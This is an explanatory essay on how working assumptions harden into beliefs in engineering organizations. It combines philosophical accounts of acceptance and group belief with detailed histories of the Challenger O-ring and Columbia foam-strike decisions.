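# How working assumptions become unquestioned beliefs in engineering organizations

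## Working from an assumption and believing it

Engineers rarely wait for proof before they start designing. They begin from working assumptions, which are propositions that people agree to act on for a stated purpose without having established them. Most of these serve their purpose and cause no harm. With some, people lose track of the conditions attached to the assumption and come to treat it as an established fact, without evidence that justifies doing so. An assumption that has changed in this way has *hardened*.

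Suppose a team has to design a platform for cooling equipment on a factory roof. Nobody has surveyed the roof, so the lead engineer writes in the design notes that it can carry 4 kilonewtons per square metre (the weight of about 400 kilograms) and adds "assumption, survey to follow". The team uses this number to start the drawings. A colleague copies it into a table of loads but leaves out the remark, because the table has no column for remarks. The team keeps postponing the survey to do more urgent work, and the lead engineer moves to another job. Two years later, a newcomer wants to add a heavier cooling unit. She looks up the limit in the table, takes it as established, and approves the change because the unit comes in just under it.

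Nobody in this story lied or decided that the limit was a fact. Philosophers distinguish between working from an assumption and believing it, which helps describe what happened.

### Acceptance and belief

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance, which people tend to treat as the same thing in everyday talk. *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, by Gilbert and Pilchman, quotes his definition of belief as a disposition, normally, to feel that a proposition is true whenever one considers the question. Acceptance is a policy of reasoning and making decisions from a proposition in a given context, even if it does not feel true. The lead engineer accepted the roof limit in this sense, whereas the newcomer believes it.

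An engineer can decide to work from a roof limit of 4 kilonewtons and switch to 3 an hour later, but she cannot decide in the same way to believe that the roof holds 4. Philosophers dispute whether people can believe at will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* sets out arguments on both sides. For engineering, it is enough that people do not ordinarily come to believe things by deciding to. An investigator who searches the minutes for the team's decision to believe the limit will therefore probably not find one.

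Acceptance, unlike belief, can also be limited to a particular context. Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. In one of Bratman's examples, quoted in Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, a man must decide whether he can afford to carry out a whole construction project at once. Each subcontractor can give him only a range of costs, so he assumes that every bill will come in at the top of its range and works out whether he would still have enough money. He accepts the highest costs only for the financing decision, and would drop that assumption if someone offered him a bet on the actual total. It would not normally be reasonable for him to believe that the bills will be high when planning his finances and disbelieve it when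 betting.

In another of Bratman's examples, a soldier doubts that he will live through the day and says so in a letter. He then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be alive to make it, because otherwise he could not plan at all.

The builder assumes the worst, so if he forgot that it was an assumption, he might split up or put off a project he could have afforded. The soldier assumes what he must in order to plan, and if he is wrong the plan is worthless. The roof limit is closer to the soldier's case. The lead engineer wrote down 4 kilonewtons because the drawings needed a number, and the true figure may be lower. Forgetting the survey could therefore bring the platform down, whereas it would have cost the factory some money if she had assumed the weakest roof anyone could expect in a building of that age.

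Paglieri doubts that acceptance in Bratman's sense is a separate attitude, though he defends a different notion under the same name. In his view, the builder believes that top-of-range costs are unlikely but possible, believes that they would ruin him, and wants to avoid ruin. Paglieri thinks these attitudes explain everything the builder does, and that Bratman's "acceptance" is at best shorthand for them. He may be right. If so, hardening needs a slightly different description, but the same things are lost. The newcomer lacks the lead engineer's belief that the figure might be wrong and her knowledge of why she chose it.

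Accepting an assumption lets work start but also ends the checking, which further explains why the loss comes so easily. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scientist who has good but not decisive evidence for a theory. If she accepts the theory, she stops inquiring into its truth and bases her own research on it. She can reopen the question if new evidence or risks appear, but someone has to decide to do so. The entry also gives Bratman's example of a person who sincerely believes that a ladder is stable but refuses to take its stability as a premise until she has tested it, because so much depends on it. The newcomer on the roof project would have needed the same habit of believing a claim without accepting it until it had been tested.

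### How a group's premise binds members who doubt it

Cohen thought that organizations accept premises and pursue goals but do not have beliefs, partly because they have no feelings. Margaret Gilbert disagrees. Her account is useful even to readers who do not care what a group belief is, because it explains how people can be bound by a premise they doubt.

A group believes something, in Gilbert's sense, if its members have a joint commitment to believe it "as a body". When acting as members, they must then speak and act as if together they were one person who held the belief. The commitment arises when everyone openly shows readiness for it, and a general murmur of assent late in a long meeting is enough. No member has to hold the belief personally. Gilbert and Pilchman mention a person who only wants the discussion to end and another who defers to someone powerful. They also describe groups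 whose members have agreed in advance to stand by whatever their leader asserts in a certain setting. Members of such a group can be committed to a belief without knowing what it is. A junior engineer is in roughly this position when the chief engineer signs a table of loads.

Once the commitment exists, a member can leave it only if all the members agree, unless the group has some other understanding. The members owe it to one another to conform, and if one of them contradicts the shared view, the others have standing to rebuke her. A member with doubts has to keep to what Gilbert and Pilchman call "the company line" or say that she personally is not sure. In the roof team, an engineer with misgivings may voice them at the design review but still has to draw to 4 kilonewtons. The minutes will probably include the team's number but leave out her remark.

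K. Brad Wray replied in *Collective belief and acceptance* (2001) that what Gilbert describes is acceptance, since a group adopts such a view as a means to its goals. Gilbert answered in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002) that acceptance has to come from the will of whoever accepts, whereas groups often arrive at a shared view without having willed it. Whether the view is called belief or acceptance makes no practical difference for the roof, because the doubting engineer draws to the same limit either way. Wray's description fits the day the team adopts the limit to get started, but Gilbert's answer fits the following two years somewhat better.

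Gilbert and Pilchman also suggest that people who have to express a view as members of a group may tend to adopt it personally, especially if they had no opinion beforehand. Acceptance would then lead directly to belief, and newcomers would be particularly susceptible. But they offer this only as a plausible supposition and report no data for it.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to change a group's view. Andersen (2017) quotes Gilbert's claim that a scientific community's collective belief can inhibit members from following up their doubts and incline them to ignore contrary evidence. In *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, Weatherall and Gilbert (2015) apply the idea to string theorists and argue that the obligations of membership help to explain several features of that community. They take those features from one physicist's account, that of Lee Smolin,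 so the case illustrates the idea more than it tests it. Wray (2024) objects that the main constraint on how a group revises its beliefs is its evidence, not any joint commitment. This seems reasonable for a science in which many people keep producing results, but evidence cannot correct a group that has stopped collecting it, as the roof team did when it shelved its survey.

### Signs of hardening

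Nobody can inspect a colleague's beliefs directly, so an account of hardening needs signs that an outsider could find in files and meetings. Four are observable:

1. The qualifier disappears from the documents. A qualifier is a condition, range or degree of doubt that belongs to a claim, such as the words "assumption, survey to follow".
2. Other work builds on the assumption. The platform, the choice of cooling units and the contract with their supplier all come to depend on 4 kilonewtons, and a lower figure would now upset every one of them.
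3. People explain contrary data within the assumption. Cracks appear in the ceiling under the platform, and the maintenance staff put them down to damp.
4. The burden of proof moves to whoever doubts. At the start, anyone who wanted to rely on the limit owed the team a survey. Two years later, anyone who wants a survey has to show that the roof is weak, and for that she would need the survey.

The qualifier can be lost without anyone intending it. Gilbert and Pilchman note that in the usual philosophical accounts belief comes in degrees and acceptance does not. In a load calculation, for example, the engineer may be 60 per cent sure of the limit, but the calculation uses only the number 4. Her doubt goes unrecorded unless she expresses it elsewhere, say in a remark or a safety margin. Numbers calculated from the 4 look as firm as any others, so a reader of the last sheet cannot tell which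 of them depend on a survey that never took place.

Dependent work alone is no cause for alarm, because teams accept a premise in order to build on it, though such work does make it harder for them to change their minds. The shift in the burden of proof is a stronger sign of belief, because it changes what the team would do if the assumption were false. Someone with good reason to doubt the assumption would no longer get the means to check it.

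### Hardening and learning

All four signs can also appear in a team that has learned something. Suppose the engineers load part of the roof with water bags to 6 kilonewtons per square metre, measure how far it sags and find that it holds. They may now strike out the remark, order heavier equipment, blame the cracks on damp and ask a doubter for her reasons. Their confidence has risen because the roof passed a test it could have failed.

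Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a size on the difference:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the assumption is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

In an example with invented figures, the team begins 60 per cent sure of the limit, which is odds of 3 to 2. If a roof that meets the limit would pass the water-bag test 95 times in 100 and a weaker roof only 10 times in 100, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5 and raises the team's confidence to about 93 per cent. If the team instead runs no test and a year passes without trouble, its confidence barely changes. The platform seldom carries anything near its limit, so the chance of a quiet year is 99 in 100 if the limit is right and 97 in 100 if it is wrong. A quiet year therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.02, and confidence rises from 60 per cent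 to a little over 60. Ten quiet years would raise it to about 65 per cent if each year counted as separate evidence, but that overstates the evidence if the weather and the loads were much the same throughout.

Quiet years are therefore only weak evidence for an assumption. Ten of them justify raising a team's confidence from 60 per cent to about 65 per cent. If the team has become nearly certain, the rest of the increase is the assumption hardening into a belief without further evidence.

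A passed test supports an assumption only under the conditions tested. If the engineers loaded only the north half of the roof, in summer, the result applies to that half without snow, and a table that gives the figure for the whole building all year round leaves out that limit. The team also learns nothing from a passed test if it would have blamed a bad result on the measuring equipment.

### Related ideas and the kinds of evidence

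Organizational researchers have named several related processes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes how people repeatedly reinterpret a departure from expected performance as acceptable. In sensemaking, people settle on an account of what is happening and then use it to interpret new events. Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the poor decisions that groups make when they strive for agreement.

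The evidence on how assumptions harden into beliefs varies in strength. Accident inquiries give the longest view, since investigators can follow one assumption through years of memos and meetings. But inquiries follow disasters, so they leave out assumptions that hardened and turned out to be true. Organization theory offers mechanisms, such as the loss of doubt as conclusions pass from person to person. Experiments on individuals and groups can isolate a cause, but they seldom last anywhere near two years. The newest material consists of statements and incident reports from AI companies, whose staff work from assumptions about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend even when nobody can check its work. Nobody has yet been able to test directly how difficult that problem will be for systems more capable than people.

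## How O-ring damage came to be accepted before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, found the cause in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back burning gas. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for four years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals. Their engineers measured the damage, wrote memos and argued about it while the shuttle kept flying. Their records show the assumptions behind the joint over nine years of tests, flights and reviews.

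### Two rings and a layer of putty

Each booster's motor was a stack of four steel cases packed with solid fuel. Where two cases met, a metal tongue on one fitted into a slot on the other. Engineers called these connections field joints because crews assembled them at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each slightly more than a quarter of an inch (7 millimetres) thick, ran round each field joint, one behind the other, and putty filled the space between them and the burning fuel. A separate joint attached the nozzle.

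Thiokol expected the seal to form by itself at ignition. Rising pressure would push the putty towards the rings, the putty would compress the air in front of it, and the air would force the first (primary) ring into the gap between the two pieces of metal. If the primary ring leaked, pressure would drive the secondary ring into the gap behind it. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch or burn the rings.

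Thiokol had based the design on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. A Titan joint had only one O-ring, but the insulation of its cases met so tightly that the ring seldom had to withstand the full pressure. In the shuttle's joint, only putty protected the rings. The second ring still made the new joint look safer than the old one, and the NASA officials who chose Thiokol in 1973 praised it for raising reliability at low cost.

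The design depended on the assumptions that hot gas would not reach the O-rings and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. Tests cast doubt on the secondary ring before the shuttle first flew, and hot gas reached an O-ring on the second flight.

### The backup ring, 1977 to 1983

In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held, but the two sides of the joint moved apart by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch (1.3 millimetres). The company's analysis had predicted that they would bend towards each other and squeeze the O-rings. This movement, called "joint rotation", loosened the grip on both rings in the first fractions of a second after ignition, especially on the secondary ring.

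Thiokol reported the result to the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters. Thiokol's engineers did not think the test proved that rotation would cause significant trouble, and they scheduled no further test to settle the matter. But Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed. In the first, he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

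NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R" in November 1980. The 1 meant that a failure could destroy the vehicle, and the R meant that a backup existed. But the same entry noted that nobody could verify the backup once the motor had passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle programme, told investigators that he would have classified a joint with that description as Criticality 1, without the R.

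After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary O-ring stopped working once the joint rotated. On 17 December they changed the joint's criticality rating from 1R to 1, removing the R that stood for redundancy. Programme rules required the joint to survive a single failure, so it now needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks signed the waiver at NASA headquarters on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. He recalled that people considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

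Managers' beliefs about the joint changed less than its official classification. Glynn Lunney, who had approved the waiver at the level below Weeks, told the Commission that he had expected both seals to work except when the dimensions of the parts combined in the worst possible way. At Marshall, Judson Lovingood, George Hardy and the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had the same understanding. Neither the official list nor the waiver included this exception. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall continued to list the joint as 1R for years.

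Unlike the roof team's table, NASA's official list still included the warning, but managers reasoned from a milder, unwritten version of it. An auditor who read only the list would have concluded that NASA no longer assumed there was a backup.

### A margin for damage, 1981 to 1984

On the shuttle's second flight, STS-2, in November 1981, hot gas burned 53 thousandths of an inch into a primary O-ring. No recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion in a field joint. Marshall did not report the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight or enter it in the centre's problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected that gas had passed through small holes in the putty and began to test how crews applied it.

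The problem stayed rare until February 1984, when 41-B, the tenth shuttle flight, returned with erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol then filed a problem report and argued that flights could continue. It calculated that a jet of gas through the putty could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 95 thousandths cut away had still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. On 30 March the top-level review approved the next flight and accepted that some erosion might occur.

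The working assumption had changed from "gas will not reach the rings" to "gas will not erode the rings so much that they fail to seal". Erosion contradicted the first assumption but was a normal result under the second. The margin was thin, because the predicted maximum erosion was 90 thousandths of an inch and tests had shown that a ring could seal with 95 thousandths missing, less than 6 per cent more. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 125 thousandths missing, and Mulloy cited that figure after the accident, but reviewers in 1984 had approved the flight on the basis of the 95 thousandths figure.

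One of the remedies, a higher-pressure leak test, made erosion more common. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air between the two rings. At low pressure the putty alone could hold the air and hide a faulty ring, so they raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the ring at ignition. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after the first increase, and to 88 per cent after the second. When asked, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell said the company had realized the two were connected.

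The trade made some sense, because a ring that cannot seal at all is worse than a good ring with a scorched patch, and the higher pressure was a better test of whether the ring could seal. But it committed NASA to a procedure that it knew would damage a part the crew's lives depended on, and it made regular erosion look like part of normal operation.

### Cold weather and a ring that never sealed, 1985

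Flight 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Hot gas passed the primary ring in a field joint on each booster, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, found the grease between the rings burned black. He told the Commission that gas leaking past the primary ring worried him more than the earlier erosion, because a ring that has already sealed loses rubber only where a jet strikes it. Gas flowing around an unsealed ring erodes it much faster, so the ring must seal before too much of it is gone.

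In February Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made such a leak more likely and that the next flight might show the same behaviour. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". At the review at his own level, Mulloy presented an 18-page analysis that marked temperature as a concern. For the top-level review on 21 February, staff had cut the analysis to a single chart that omitted temperature. The chart rated the risk acceptable because of limited exposure and "redundancy", a claim NASA had officially given up 26 months earlier.

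Thiokol then measured how well a ring could stay in contact with the metal as the joint opened. Engineers squeezed a ring between two plates, then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed the real joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. A motor reaches full pressure in about 0.6 seconds, so even at 75°F the ring would regain contact too late unless gas pressure pushed it into place first.

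In June, technicians in Utah took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 171 thousandths of an inch, almost twice the supposed maximum of 90. The secondary ring had held but lost 32 thousandths. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only to a ring that sealed. He said this one had probably been faulty from the start and had gone undetected because a leak check at 100 pounds per square inch could miss a bad ring behind good putty. Later nozzle joints would get the check at 200, as the field joints already did.

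Sally Ride, an astronaut on the investigating panel, asked him why the failure of the analysis for one joint had not made him doubt the analysis for the other. His explanation may have been correct for that ring, but it did not settle the matter because, according to the Commission's table, gas also got past primary rings in nozzle joints that had received the 200-pound check, on flight 51-G in June and flight 61-B in November.

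After 51-B, Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, then waived it for each of the next six flights. He took the constraint to mean that he had to check whether new damage lay within past experience. Russell understood a constraint to mean that no launch could go ahead until everyone agreed that the problem was under control. Neither Russell nor the top two levels of NASA management knew that this constraint existed.

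Headquarters received a detailed briefing on 19 August 1985. Thiokol and Marshall listed all the erosion to date and described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical". They also advised that it was safe to continue flying if crews checked every joint at 200 pounds and met the requirements for cleanliness and ring squeeze. The Commission judged that the history in this briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight.

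Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seal, but it struggled to get staff and equipment. Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened his report of 1 October 1985 with the word "HELP!" In December Marshall wanted old problems off its list, and Russell wrote a memo proposing that NASA close the O-ring entries while the repair was still under development. When the chairman of the commission that investigated the accident later asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

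### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a telephone conference with NASA managers at Marshall in Alabama and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest ring temperature at any previous launch.

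According to testimony collected by the Commission, Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation from Thiokol, the contractor, but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. He also pointed to two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a joint. Somebody mentioned that a primary ring on flight 61-A had leaked at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly replied that the leak on 51-C had been far worse, but he could not quantify his concern when the others asked him to.

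Thiokol's side left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers settled the matter among themselves, reasoning that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed.

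In Florida, Thiokol's representative Allan McDonald argued that NASA could not accept a launch below 40°F because he understood the motor to be qualified only down to that temperature. Mulloy answered that the limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this interpretation was absurd because such a large mass of fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold.

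Lund later described how the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol was used to defending its claim that the boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove this, and hardly anyone could have, since seals of the same kind had often held. Some later writers have attributed the decision to groupthink, although the engineers disagreed openly for much of the evening. Thiokol faxed its approval shortly before midnight, and Challenger lifted off with its joints at 31°F, 22 degrees below the previous minimum.

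### What damage and safe returns can prove

In an appendix titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the panel, objected to the claim that the rings had "a safety factor of three". Officials had derived the figure from flight 51-C, where erosion reached a third of the ring's radius, and from an experiment in which a ring failed only when the cut was as deep as the full radius. Feynman compared the rings to a bridge built to stand three times its expected load as protection against the unexpected. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor left, because the design did not allow for any cracks.

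Wear can be acceptable in a part when its cause and rate are known, which is why mechanics can let brake pads wear to a set thickness before replacing them. Nobody knew this about the O-rings, which eroded on some flights and joints and not on others. Thiokol predicted the depth of erosion with a formula fitted to data from a similar material, but some of those data points were twice or half the value the formula gave. On that scatter alone, a predicted erosion of 90 thousandths of an inch could be 180, well beyond the 125 that a ring had survived in the laboratory. Feynman's main objection was to "believing the answer" such a model gave.

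Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely they thought the loss of a shuttle was. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100 per flight, and managers 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he remarked, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Engineers' estimates for the main engines alone ranged from 1 in 300 at Marshall to 1 in 10,000 at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100.

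The shuttle's 24 safe returns before Challenger did little to decide between the two estimates. If each flight carries the same independent risk, the chance of 24 successes in a row is:

at 1 in 100: 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

at 1 in 100,000: 0.99999²⁴ ≈ 0.9998

Dividing the second by the first gives about 1.3, so the flight record was about 1.3 times as likely at the managers' rate as at the engineers'. Someone who started out undecided between the two figures should have ended up about 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure. Raising the ratio to ten would have taken about 230 flights without a loss. But the loss of Challenger was a thousand times more likely at the engineers' rate than at the managers'.

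Counting only returns also leaves out most of what the flights had to teach. Feynman pointed out that a high risk would show itself in troubles and near failures long before a disaster, and the eroded rings were just such signs. Officials cited the flights that had survived the erosion as evidence that erosion was safe. He compared this to Russian roulette, where a first shot that goes off harmlessly says little about the next. (Near-miss experiments have since found the same tendency to take luck for safety.)

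Feynman found that NASA had similarly loosened its rules for the main engines. To certify a turbine for a given running time, NASA had originally required two samples to run for twice that time without failing. When cracks appeared in the blades of one turbine after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, removing the factor of two. Officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, since inspectors would find cracks in time. Feynman conceded that this might be true, but nobody had established that cracks always grew slowly enough.

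### Vaughan's account

Diane Vaughan studied the same history to find out how the decisions had looked to the people who made them. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she first expected to find that scarce money and a tight schedule had driven managers to break the rules. She picked the three most controversial violations in the Commission's report for close study, but in the thirteenth month of the project she discovered that these actions had all complied with NASA's procedures. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985.

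Diane Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 per cent of those interviewed had never testified before the presidential commission. She also conducted her own interviews, and told Times Higher Education that the engineers Roger Boisjoly and Leon Ray had been "very good tutors". The documents matter most because engineers wrote them before the accident. A manager who testifies after a fatal accident may be honest, but he has a strong reason to remember believing that the joint was safe.

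In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described a sequence that repeated itself over the years:

1. A test or flight produces a signal of potential danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledge it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

After the O-rings on flight 41-B came back eroded, Thiokol filed a report. Its engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and their tests showed that a ring would still seal with 95 thousandths missing. The review accepted the possibility of erosion, and 41-C flew. Each time damage appeared, people compared it with the damage they had last accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed for none. No single step was large, which is why Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. The Commission had already noticed part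 of this process. Staff followed up only anomalies outside past experience, and each anomaly they accepted became part of that experience.

Vaughan used two further ideas to explain why nobody stopped the sequence. "Culture of production" was her term for the priorities that people at NASA and its contractors took for granted, such as keeping to schedule and budget and following procedure. These priorities made it seem ordinary to fly with known flaws inside tested limits. She adds in *System Effects* that almost every mission returned with anomalies in many parts, so erosion did not stand out as it does in hindsight. "Structural secrecy" was her term for how hierarchy, specialization and report formats keep knowledge from those who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything, as when the 18 pages were cut to one chart. She told Columbia Magazine four decades later that engineers also had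 no way to watch the rings in flight, so they learned only from boosters that had come back.

### Did managers knowingly gamble?

Many people took a simpler story from the Commission's report, in which managers knew the joint was dangerous and took a chance. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's view as being that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard. That phrase combines two charges, since a person who should have known may not have. There is evidence for the harsher charge, that they knew. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, and nobody told the officials with final authority over the launch about the engineers' objections.

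Mulloy's earlier conduct is hard to reconcile with the view that managers knowingly gambled. After 51-C he sent an urgent message asking for a recap of every case of erosion, and after 51-B he imposed the launch constraint himself. On the night before the Challenger launch, he repeated a rationale that dated from 1982. Feynman, who criticized NASA's managers, wrote that officials had "fooled themselves". Vaughan's finding that managers followed the rules does not settle the question, because a person can gamble while following every procedure. The documents support her view that managers mostly believed what they wrote, but some may have had private doubts. Sincere belief would not excuse the decision, because NASA could have stopped flying until it had a better joint.

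### Had the engineers accepted the risk?

Boisjoly's memo of 31 July 1985 seems to complicate another objection, that engineers like him never took the damage for normal. He wrote that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been "to fly without fear of failure" while the company looked for a solution, and that this position had changed because of mission 51-B. At the hearings he described test results that had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", by which he meant conditions within past experience. He had accepted the joint only under those conditions, and on 27 January 1986 he fought to keep that limit.

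Others had stronger doubts. Leon Ray had rejected the design since 1977, and by the end of 1985 Ebeling was telling colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors. He admitted that he had not said so "to the right people". Vaughan's account therefore describes the official position of NASA and Thiokol better than the beliefs of everyone who worked there. Under Gilbert's theory of group belief, a group can hold a belief that some of its members do not share. Doubts were strongest among the people closest to the hardware and weakened at each level of review above them.

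### Was it a failure of data analysis?

A third explanation, which does not depend on a theory of belief, is that the managers left out relevant data. On the night before the launch, they compared temperatures only for flights that had suffered O-ring damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. It concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the connection between low temperature and damage, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried one out.

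The strength of the connection depends on what one counts. The Commission's figures cover only the field joints, although its table of flights also lists the nozzle joints. The higher leak-check pressure is another complication, since NASA adopted it for field joints just before the first cold launch, and it could by itself explain why the later flights had more damage. Counting again from the table gives the following:

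| What is counted | Damaged flights, 63°F or below | Damaged flights, 66°F or above | Chance that every cold flight is damaged if temperature is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all 24 flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 1 in 300 |
| Field joints, the 15 flights checked at 200 pounds | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 90 |
| Field or nozzle joints, all 24 flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 | 1 in 11 |

The link between cold and O-ring damage holds among flights with the same leak check, but it is much weaker when nozzle joints are also counted. All three probabilities somewhat overstate the evidence because the dividing line at 65°F was drawn after the fact. The twenty warm flights also include STS-4, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. Still, a plot of the field-joint data would have given Boisjoly the numbers that the others kept asking him for. It could not have shown how a ring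 would behave at 31°F, which was far outside the data, and that uncertainty was itself a reason to wait.

Poor analysis and an unquestioned belief can both be part of the explanation. The engineers learned of the cold forecast the afternoon before the launch, and Lund recalled that they were still making charts while the first ones were being sent to Marshall. A proper comparison of O-ring damage with temperature would have had to be made in the year after flight 51-C. Thiokol had named cold as a factor in February 1985, but the chart for the top-level review omitted it, and temperature did not come up when the company presented its seal work to Marshall that September.

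## How foam strikes came to be treated as harmless before Columbia

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning from a 16-day mission, killing all seven people on board. Insulating foam from the shuttle's fuel tank had hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch, and hot gas entered the wing through the damage during re-entry. As with Challenger's O-rings, NASA had known about the underlying problem for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces foam loss back to the first shuttle flight in 1981. It also reprints e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts from Columbia's last mission, all recorded before anyone knew how the flight would end.

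### A tank that was not supposed to shed debris

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F (−183°C) and liquid hydrogen at −423°F (−253°C). Without insulation, ice would have formed on the tank, broken off at launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The manufacturer therefore sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam. Workers shaped thicker foam by hand over some of the fittings. Two of these hand-shaped pieces, called "bipod ramps", covered fittings at the forward attachment between tank and orbiter.

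The original specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, except material that heating would normally wear away. The orbiter's designers relied on this and required its heat shield to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds (0.008 joules), roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from a table.

The assumption proved wrong on the first flight, when debris from the tank damaged the tiles and technicians had to replace more than 300 of them. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris the tank would shed. Five years later, Arnold Aldrich cited foam strikes to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the shuttle programme managed risk.

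Photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which the Board had images. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across, and foam probably caused most of these. The left bipod ramp lost foam on at least seven flights, about 10 per cent of the 72 with pictures good enough to show such a loss. NASA missed two of the seven until the Board made it review its old images.

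NASA treated the early foam losses from the ramp as "In-Flight Anomalies", which meant that someone had to solve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. But after the first known loss, on STS-7 in 1983, managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles, and the review documents contain no mention of correcting the foam. In 1990 engineers made small holes in the foam to let trapped gas escape, although they were not certain that gas was the cause. That year NASA also began calling foam debris a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of repairs between flights. In 1992, for the first time, it launched a shuttle while a debris anomaly from the previous flight was still open.

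Foam became a serious concern again after STS-87, which launched in November 1997 and returned with 109 dents larger than an inch. Over the next nine flights, engineers tried thinner foam and more vent holes. Managers then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which according to the Board was simply the previous level. NASA was now comparing foam loss with earlier foam loss instead of with the requirement that there be none.

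### "In-family" and "accepted risk"

NASA formally defined the labels it gave to problems. An "in-family" problem was one NASA had already experienced, analysed and understood. An "accepted risk" was a known and understood threat that nobody could completely eliminate, arising from circumstances that were unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that the threat was understood and did not endanger the crew or vehicle.

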